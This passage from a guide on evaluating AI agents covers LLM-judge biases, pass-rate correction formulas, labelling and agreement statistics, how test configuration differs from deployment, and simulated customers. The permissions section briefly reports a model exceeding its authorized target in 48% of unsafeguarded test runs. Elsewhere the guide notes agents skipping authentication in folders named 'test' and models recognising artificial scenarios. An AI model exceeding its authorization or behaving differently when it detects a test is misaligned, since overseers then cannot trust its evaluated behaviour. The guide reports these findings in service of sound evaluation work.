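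A judge that sees only the final output can appear to detect faults that it has no way of seeing. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, yet a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. It can't have detected the faults, because it received exactly the same text for the correct runs and flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all of the faults and none of 100 correct runs. An evaluator who tests a judge with planted faults should therefore subtract the judge's flag rate on the matching correct runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones.

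Real failures can be harder to spot than planted ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could distinguish true successes from false claims of success on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. No combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random true success above a random false claim, and guessing gives 0.5.

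### Position, length, style and the agent's own word

A judge that compares two answers may prefer whichever comes first, and swapping the order reveals this bias. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies in both orders, and the judges gave the same result both times for 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), most of the 16 judges reversed their verdicts more often on a harder benchmark, three of them at least 2.4 times as often, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed theirs less often. Judges that grade one transcript at a time avoid this order bias.

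Length matters for transcripts as well as for chat replies. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer transcripts among the biases of judges that compare agents' work. It also lists overlooking calls to tools that don't exist and wrong values passed to real ones. A reference answer gives some protection against the preference for length. When Shahidi and colleagues padded patches to the size of the merged change, their judge passed none of them. But comparison with a reference can also penalize length unfairly. On two related benchmarks, agents working at higher effort wrote larger patches than the reference and lost marks for the extra changes, whether or not they were useful.

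To test the effect of style, Shahidi and colleagues had an agent narrate its work in Early Modern English. Its pass rate fell from 76% to 66%, but the drop could easily be chance with only 38 tasks, and the odd instruction may have made the agent's work worse.

Judges that see only an agent's own account of its work pass nearly everything, as the table shows. But the account seems to do little harm when the judge also sees the work itself. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly added the agent's closing message to some of the patches that three judges were grading. Acceptance of failed patches changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, with every interval including zero. This is an average for judges that saw a patch and a short message, and it may not hold for long transcripts.

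Judges may also favour models from their own developer, though not predictably. In Han and Kim's data, three of the five judges did so, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models.

### Correcting the pass rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on pass/fail verdicts. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of successful trials that it passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of failed trials that it fails. If the agent's true success rate is $p$, the judge passes $p\,Se$ of all trials correctly and $(1-p)(1-Sp)$ of them wrongly. The observed pass rate is the sum:

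$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 70% of the airline agent's conversations. If it passes 95% of the good conversations (Se = 0.95) and fails 80% of the bad ones (Sp = 0.80), the corrected rate is 0.50/0.75, or 67%. If the agent is more persuasive and the judge fails only 60% of the bad ones, but still passes 70% overall, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.55, or 55%.

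The raw score is not always too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it overstates weak agents and understates strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel at

$$p = \frac{1-Sp}{2-Se-Sp}$$

which is 80% for the first judge above.

The correction in the previous section used the shares of passes and fails that were wrong, which depend on how often the agent succeeds. With Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.80, 90% of passes are correct for an agent that succeeds 67% of the time, but only 67% are correct for one that succeeds 30% of the time. Se and Sp don't inherently depend on the success rate, so an evaluator can apply them to new trials if the judge is equally accurate on those trials. Lee and colleagues assume this when they show that their correction remains valid despite a shift between the labelled trials and the test.

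### The same judge, another agent

Li tested that condition on 35 public coding agents and 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges read each bug report and patch without running any code, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. Typical sensitivity was high, but specificity was poor and varied enormously:

| Judge | Median share of failed patches accepted | Range across agents |
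|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

The agents failed different tasks, which explains some of the spread. But when Li compared failures on the same task, the judges still accepted those from the top half of agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the bottom half. A strong agent's wrong patch probably looks more like a right one. The pattern appeared again in eight configurations of a different scaffold on the same tasks.

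Some of these apparent errors may come from faulty tests. Li had another model re-examine a sample of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of them. These contradictions were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, so they don't explain the pattern.

Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on an older version of the agent can make them less accurate. In Li's study of 20 pairs of successive versions, the difference that judges reported between two versions was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases. The correction magnifies errors because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which was typically between 0.19 and 0.38 for these judges, so a 5-point error becomes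 one of 13 to 26 points. About a third of the corrected rates fell below 0% or above 100%, a clear sign that the error rates don't fit the agent.

Error rates also depend on the kind of task, and the direction of the effect can't be assumed. When other agents had solved the same task, judges accepted more failures on web tasks but fewer on coding tasks. An airline would therefore need separate error rates for date changes and refund disputes.

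### How many transcripts to label

Se and Sp come from a sample that people have labelled, so they carry their own uncertainty. With $n$ judged trials, and $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures in the labelled sample, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

The airline's judge, with q = 0.70 over 500 tasks run once each, gives these standard errors:

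| Transcripts labelled at random | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 3.9 points |
| 800 | 3.1 points |
| Se and Sp known exactly | 2.7 points |

The uncorrected 70% is off by 3 points, but its standard error of 2.0 points makes it look more precise than any corrected figure. With 50 labels, the uncertainty the correction adds outweighs the bias it removes. About 200 labels is a reasonable start for one agent and one kind of task. Judges with lower Se and Sp need far more labels, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can make both the estimate and its interval unstable.

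The formula assumes independent trials. If the evaluator ran each task five times, resampling whole tasks, with their labels, gives a more honest interval.

A judge saves little labelling when comparing two similar versions of an agent. Li simulated audits in which an evaluator knew the true results of both versions on 80 tasks. Those results alone gave an interval for the difference between the versions that was 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts on all 250 tasks, adjusted for its errors on the 80, narrowed the interval to 14.2 points. Similar versions mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so the judge has to be right about the few on which they differ.

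### Why more judges may not help

If three judges each err on 20% of trials, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two err together:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The error rate nearly halves. If all three err on the same trials, it stays at 20%.

Measured panels lie between these extremes. When the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined vote carries about as much information as

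$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, and that neither different model families nor different prompts eliminated the shared errors. Since the value can never exceed $1/\rho$, a panel with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth less than three independent judges however many members it had.

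These panels judged short texts, but the results for agents are also mixed. On τ-bench, Li's four judges had biases in opposite directions, and requiring three of them to accept a conversation reduced the error in comparing two agents to 2.7 points or less. On SWE-bench Verified, where the biases were in the same direction, a majority vote was off by 4.3 points, slightly more than the average single judge. Asking the same judge again helps even less. In Shahidi and colleagues' related benchmarks, up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, but repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores.

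### Drawing and labelling the sample

The evaluator should draw the transcripts at random from the trials that the judge will grade, separately for each agent and kind of task. If failures are rare, the evaluator can draw extra transcripts from those the judge graded as failures, but must then reweight the sample to the original proportions before calculating sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp).

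As in the transcript reviews, two people label the sample independently, and the evaluator records their disagreements before a third person settles them. The two labelers apply the deployers' written standard of success and shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the model's name. The expert audit of *Benchmark Factory* had one rater per task, who saw the model names and the judge's reasoning. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the verdicts look better than they were.

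How often the two people agreed limits what anyone can learn about the judge, but the raw percentage is a poor measure. If 90% of transcripts are successes, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement two raters would reach by labelling at random with their own pass rates. In this example both are 0.90, and kappa is zero. Other designs need other statistics, as Stanford AIMS Lab and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explain:

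| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two raters, pass/fail | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters, ordered scale such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, pass/fail, equal number per transcript | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing labels, or a varying number of raters | Krippendorff's alpha |

Running one judge several times is not a case for any of these, because there is no second rater.

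Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no agreement statistic corrected for chance. This share isn't an estimate for the whole field, because some of the 26 grade only with programs and Caban picked the papers to cover different kinds of failure. Caban also judged that 80% of the papers used a wrong statistic, reported one incompletely or had none. That figure is less certain, since Caban and three language models coded the same papers and arrived at shares from 61% to 84%.

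Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide a deployment. A strict 0.80 rule would exclude the judge in *BankerToolBench*, which reached a kappa of 0.76 with bankers, but it would also exclude some of the bankers, whose agreement with one another ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It makes more sense to compare the judge with the people it replaces. By that standard, the judge on another benchmark, PHMForge, is plainly the weaker rater. Its alpha was 0.61, against 0.74 to 0.82 between people, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026).

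The evaluator has to check the judge again whenever the judge or the agent changes. For a new judge model or prompt, regrading the old labelled transcripts is enough to detect a shift in grading. A new agent's transcripts have to be labelled too, because they may mislead the judge more often than the old agents' transcripts did.

### Agreement is not correctness

Two judges with the same kappa can bias the measured pass rate in opposite directions. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. A judge with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.80 has a kappa of 0.75 and gives a pass rate of 57.5%. A judge with those two values swapped has the same kappa but gives a pass rate of 42.5%. Evaluators should therefore report Se and Sp alongside any agreement statistic.

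Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In Shahidi and colleagues' audit, experts considered five of 58 verdicts wrong. In all five, the judge had failed an agent for not supplying details of the merged patch, such as particular values, that the task description omitted. A second judge with the same merged patch would probably have failed those agents too. Human labellers can make this mistake as easily as a judge, so they need the instructions that the agent received as well as the answer key.

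### Does the ranking survive a change of judge?

As people often argue in defense of judges, a judge can rank agents correctly even if its scores are too high or too low. By the formula for $q$, this holds when the judge has the same Se and Sp for both agents. The gap between them is then multiplied by Se + Sp − 1 and the order stays the same, so a 10-point lead appears as 7.5 points with the airline's judge. If the error rates differ between agents, the order can flip. For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 65% with Sp = 0.80, while one that succeeds 55% of the time scores 70% if the judge's Sp for it is only 0.60.

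Judges' rankings are reliable when agents differ widely in performance. On Shahidi and colleagues' related benchmarks, a judge from another developer gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real workplace sessions, also found that some judges gave higher scores overall than others, but capable judges still separated strong systems from weak ones, and most changes in rank were in the middle. In *GAUGE* (2026), every judge's ranking of the full set of agents correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 with the ranking by verifiable reward. Among the top 11 agents, which were nearly equal, the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.51, and frontier judges did no better.

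A judge can also reverse the order of agents whose scores aren't close. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge τ-bench's retail conversations, where the database check put Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.0 points ahead of GPT-4o. The judge put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. The airline and retail policies tell the agent not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check ignores the rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of the cases where it rejected a Claude conversation that had passed the check. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the company cares about the rule, and an evaluator should settle that before comparing agents.

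Judges can also report progress that tests don't show. One update to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding agent changed its success on tests by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The judges GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol estimated gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Eight of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair showed an improvement like this that the tests did not show, even though each judge's overall ranking of the 35 agents broadly matched the ranking from the tests.

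A second judge from another developer is a common safeguard when there are no human labels. Han and Kim tested it on 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so comparing them caught no errors. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but left a result for only eight pairs, seven of them correct. Without human labels, an evaluator can't know whether the second judge is as accurate as Gemini or as unreliable as Luna.

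## Comparing the test configuration with deployment

Even when the grader is right and the agent has never seen the tasks, a score applies only to the configuration tested. The people who deploy the agent may give it other tools, less memory or a different way of accessing the model. Any of these changes can shift the success rate by more than the difference between two leading models' scores.

As with contamination and faulty graders, repeated trials can't reveal such a shift, because they all share its cause. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with no limits on memory and processor use than with strict ones. At the noise level of the earlier worked example, an evaluator who ran 50 tasks 25 times each under the strict limits would get a standard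 error of about 1 point, but the results wouldn't reveal the 6-point difference. To find such effects, the evaluator has to compare each part of the test with the target setting.

### The model and the route to it

Many companies host the same open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, tested several of these models on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond through different providers. It averaged four runs and kept everything else constant. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies, some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, and some rejected requests because of rate limits. Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

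Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the request still failed after three retries, so failed connections account for part of the difference. A faulty provider lowers the score, which understates the agent's performance if the deployer will use a better provider. If the deployer will use the same provider, the low score is accurate because users will get the same cut-off replies.

Failed requests affect agent evaluations more than question-answering tests because one agent trial takes many requests. If 1% of requests fail and a trial makes 30, then 26% of trials contain at least one failure. Retrying each failed request once cuts that share to 0.3% if failures are independent. Rate limits tend to cause failures in bursts, so the actual benefit is smaller.

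The programming interface can affect scores even when the provider is the same. Epoch AI cites the model developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reports an improvement of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. Both figures come from vendors that want people to use their interfaces.

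To detect these problems, the evaluator can send a few dozen tasks through both routes and count the failed, empty and cut-off replies. The evaluator can also check that settings reach the model. In Epoch AI's test, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers. GPT-OSS therefore performed the same at all three effort levels, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that effort makes no difference.

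### The scaffold

According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, compared three scaffolds on identical tasks, each with two variants of the model DeepSeek-V4:

| Scaffold | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite (80 tasks), Flash / Pro | SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks), Flash / Pro |
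|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 76.25% / 77.50% | 58.67% / 58.33% |
| OpenHands | 68.75% / 67.50% | 51.67% / 51.67% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.75% / 56.25% | 55.67% / 55.67% |

Switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 21 points, while switching model variants changed them by at most 2.5. OpenHands scored higher than mini-SWE-agent on one benchmark and lower on the other, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each combination was run only once. SWE-agent scored significantly higher than mini-SWE-agent on the first benchmark and significantly higher than OpenHands on the second.

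A scaffold understates a model's ability when the model can't use the scaffold's tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that some models often failed to call the tools they had, which ended the trial. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with the paper's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Those models are old, but developers still train models to suit particular scaffolds. A high rate of malformed tool calls in the transcripts suggests that the model and scaffold are poorly matched. A scaffold tuned to the benchmark can instead overstate the model's ability, since the gains may not carry over to other work.

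The largest effect measured so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games whose rules the agent must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harnesses differ in how the model keeps track of earlier moves, which is really part of the scaffold. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit the model's context window.

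OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar comparison with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the finding.

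The harness also changed how much other settings mattered. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, although scores that close to 100% had little room to vary.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch report made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 points rather than 92.

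### Instructions and tools

Wiedmann and colleagues' October 2026 study, whose run-to-run noise came up earlier, varied five parts of the configuration. These were the information the agent received, whether it reasoned in writing and kept that reasoning, how strongly the prompt asked it to verify its answer, its time limit, and the size of its model. For each part, Wiedmann and colleagues took the gap between the highest and lowest average result across its settings and divided it by the typical spread between runs of one configuration:

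| Part varied | Classifying DNA | Estimating redshift | Folding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Written reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to verify | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The information given to the agent ranged from the bare task to full instructions for solving it. A benchmark with detailed instructions will therefore overstate the performance of an agent whose users write two-line requests, and one with terse instructions may understate the performance of an agent that works from a company's good documentation. However, the five parts' order of importance depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5 instead of the Qwen models in the table, the time limit mattered more than the information.

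Asking the agent to verify its work had little effect, but giving it a tool that scored its draft against the correct answer improved results on every task for both models tested. Real users can't supply such a tool, though a good test suite is a weaker version of it. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding missing tools improved performance by over 10%.

Some tools are easy to overlook, and Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) gives the example of language servers, which report errors in code as someone writes it. Developers' machines usually have one, and agents use its warnings to fix mistakes before the first build. A bare test container may have none, so the test would understate the agent's performance. The evaluator can compare the tools installed in each environment and search failed transcripts for commands that the test machine didn't recognize.

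### Tokens, time and retries

A test with a smaller budget than the target setting usually understates the agent's performance. Kirgis and colleagues cite cyber exercises by the UK AI Security Institute in which performance grew logarithmically with the number of tokens. If each tenfold increase in tokens added 10 points, a test capped at one million tokens would give a score 17 points below what an attacker using 50 million tokens could achieve with the same agent.

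Longer time limits don't always improve results. In Wiedmann and colleagues' study, they let more runs finish with the small and medium models but lowered the average result. The drop largely persisted among configurations that finished under every limit, so it wasn't caused only by weak runs that would otherwise have timed out. The researchers suggest that an agent without enough information or ability spends the extra time on an unproductive approach. With the large model, both the completion rate and the average result rose.

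If the token budget is smaller in deployment than in the test, the transcripts give a first estimate of the deployed success rate. Suppose 300 of 500 trials passed, but 60 of those passes used more tokens than the deployed budget allows. Counting those 60 as failures lowers the success rate from 60% to 48%. The true rate may be higher, because an agent that is told its limit may use fewer tokens. If the test budget is smaller, the transcripts show how many trials it cut off but not how those trials would have ended.

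Some scaffolds generate several patches and submit the best one, so their scores overstate what a user gets from a single attempt. Brand and Denain prefer single-attempt scores because they are closer to the experience of using a product like Claude Code. But a company whose product makes three attempts and tests each one should evaluate it with the same procedure.

### Memory and processor limits

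Anthropic noticed the effect of memory because its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended resources even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks. Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict limits to no limits.

Under strict resource limits, 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors. At three times the recommended resources, only 2.1% did, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40) because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. When resources were raised further, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while the error rate fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents install large packages and run demanding tests that they couldn't run before.

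A memory limit can also favour one model over another. In a task that requires fitting a statistical network, some models first install a standard set of data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the code for the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The limit has a smaller effect on tasks that need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, providing five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

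It is better to rerun crashed trials with more memory than to drop them from the data, because Anthropic's results suggest that dropping them overcorrects. If an agent scores 50% and 5.8% of its trials crash, dropping those trials raises the score to 53%. Peak memory use in the successful trials shows whether a smaller machine would cause problems in deployment.

Anthropic also saw pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though it didn't measure this. Repeating trials can help if the evaluator spreads them over several days, because five trials run in the same hour share the same traffic.

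### Operating system and file names

Agents normally use the PowerShell command line on Windows and bash on Linux. Models' training data contains far more bash, and Microsoft finds that models write it more fluently and recover from errors in it more reliably. When Microsoft ran the same prompts on both systems with four models, several chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. A Linux test will therefore probably overstate how well an agent performs for developers who use Windows, though Microsoft gives no success rates that would show by how much.

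User and folder names can also affect results. Microsoft tested whether agents would choose Azure, its cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. But the test ran under a user called `azureuser`, so that name appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and Microsoft couldn't tell whether the name was the reason. Microsoft also reports that agents skip authentication and simplify error handling in folders with names like `poc` (proof of concept) or `test`. It published no figures for these observations, but they're easy to check by running the same tasks once in the original folder and once in a folder called `/workspace/project`.

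### Permissions, safeguards and human help

Test containers often let an agent act without restriction inside them. If the deployed agent needs approval to install a package, the test overstates how much the agent can finish on its own. Counting the passes that depended on actions requiring approval in deployment shows how much of the score may not carry over.

A score can be too low or too high if the agent's safeguards differ between the test and deployment. A filter that blocks harmless security work turns successes into failures, and Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmarks count refusals as failures. These failures are real for a company that will deploy the agent with that filter, but the score understates what the model can do for someone who gets around the filter. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorized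 target 48% of the time. That figure would overstate misbehaviour in a product whose safeguards stop some of these attempts.

Most benchmarks give the agent no human help. Suppose a coding agent writes a correct patch 60% of the time, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and the agent repairs half of those on a second try. The share of correct patches rises to

$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.76$$

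The unaided score understates the result with a reviewer by 16 points, but it also leaves out the time the reviewer spends. Benchmarks that include a person usually simulate one, and the simulated person's behaviour has to be checked separately.

### Standard, strongest or deployed

The evaluator has to decide which configuration to test, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the score.

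A standard configuration is best for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety tests every model with the same scaffold, which offers only a command line, so that no model benefits from its developer's own software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents its tools, token limits and environment, and gives every revision a version number. Scores improved significantly after Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

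The same scaffold can suit some models better than others, as the failed tool calls show. But adapting it to each model makes the models harder to compare directly, and evaluators may keep adjusting it until the score looks good.

Risk assessment calls for the strongest configuration that evaluators can build, with good tools, a large budget and no safeguards. If a dangerous capability appears only with a better scaffold, anyone who builds that scaffold can use it, so a low score from a basic set-up is poor evidence of safety. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled from 13.3% after changes to how the scaffold handled its memory. Even the strongest known configuration gives only a provisional estimate of the most a model can do, because someone may find a better configuration later.

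Choosing the highest-scoring of many configurations favors those that got lucky in testing. If ten configurations are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Running the chosen configuration again with fresh trials removes this error, but it doesn't show that the configuration works on other tasks.

To predict performance in everyday use, the evaluator should test the deployed configuration. The drawback is that products change. Coding tools, for example, update themselves, sometimes with new system prompts that nobody outside the developer can see. Microsoft points out that users get these updates too, so the updates don't make the test differ from actual use, but they do make old scores out of date.

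OpenAI advises people who compare models to rely on evaluations that use the settings in its own products. This is good advice for someone choosing a product, who needs to see how each candidate would actually run, even if one has a better scaffold. Someone who wants to know how models perform with identical, minimal support still needs the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels.

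### Comparing the settings for a coding agent

Suppose a software company has a benchmark score for a coding agent and wants its developers to use the agent on their own code. A difference between the benchmark setup and the developers' setup needs a test if it could change the company's decision and the company can't tell from the existing transcripts whether it matters.

| Part | Benchmark test | Company's setting | Likely error in the benchmark score | Test needed? |
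|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | Fixed version from the developer | Same version from a cloud provider | Too high if the provider cuts off replies | Yes, a short one |
| Scaffold | Simple standard loop | Commercial coding product | Probably too low | Yes |
| Instructions | Detailed bug reports | Two-line requests | Too high | Yes |
| Tools | Command line and file editor | Also a language server | Too low | Yes, together with the scaffold |
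| Tokens and time | 2 million tokens, no time limit | 500,000 tokens, 20 minutes | Too high if successful trials used more | Only if the transcripts show many that did |
| Retries | One attempt | One attempt | None | No |
| Memory | 32 GB | 16 GB | Too high if successful trials needed more | Only if peak use exceeded 16 GB |
| Operating system | Linux | Windows | Probably too high | Yes |
| File paths | Neutral folder name | Folders named after projects | Unknown | Yes, on a few tasks |
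| Permissions | Unrestricted inside the container | Approval to install packages | Too high | Only if many passes installed packages |
| Safeguards | None | Filter on security requests | Too high for security bugs | Yes, on those bugs |
| Human help | None | A developer reviews every patch | Too low for the team's output | Yes, in a trial with developers |

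## Simulated users and models that recognise a test

The simulated customer is also part of the test configuration. If it is easier to deal with than real customers, it raises the agent's score in every trial. The agent's model may also recognise that the scenario is artificial and behave differently.

### How a language model plays the customer

In τ-bench, the model that plays the customer works from a hidden instruction. One example from Yao and colleagues describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

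At each turn, the simulator receives this instruction and the conversation so far, and writes the next message. It isn't shown the agent's tool calls, so when it sends the stop signal, it is relying only on the agent's claim that the request is done.

Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database is correct. This makes grading easy, but it also gives the simulated customer a complete plan with a fallback, whereas real customers often work out what they want during the conversation.

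### What people do differently

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with 451 people. Three people played the customer in each of 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. GPT-4o differed from the people in several ways:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
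|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained more, while simulators politely tried another way.

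The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. With four models trained specially to imitate people, the rate was lower than with real people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions.

*MIMESIS* (2026) attributes the excess cooperation to developers training assistant models to be helpful and explicit, which makes them poor at playing someone vague or impatient. Adding "you are impatient" to the prompt may not fix this, because people's patience depends on the conversation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people answered fewer questions from a trained assistant, a result the simulated model of impatience had not predicted. They may have stopped answering once they felt they had said enough.

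### People in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) tested whether simulators represent some groups of customers better than others. The agent was always GPT-4o, and only the simulator changed. The agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark in training, so the 9-point difference doesn't necessarily reflect its skill at playing a customer.

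To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, against 50% with the simulator. This small gap hides larger errors in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it managed only 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such gaps as an expected calibration error:

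$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants it was 15.1 points.

Part of this error probably arises because the same five runs determined a task's level and supplied its simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 31% has a 16% chance of failing all five runs, so the hardest group may include tasks that failed by chance. Those tasks would have a higher success rate in new runs, even with the same simulator. Running the simulator again after sorting would remove this effect.

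The differences between groups of people don't have this problem, because the simulated results are the same for every group. These are the figures for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

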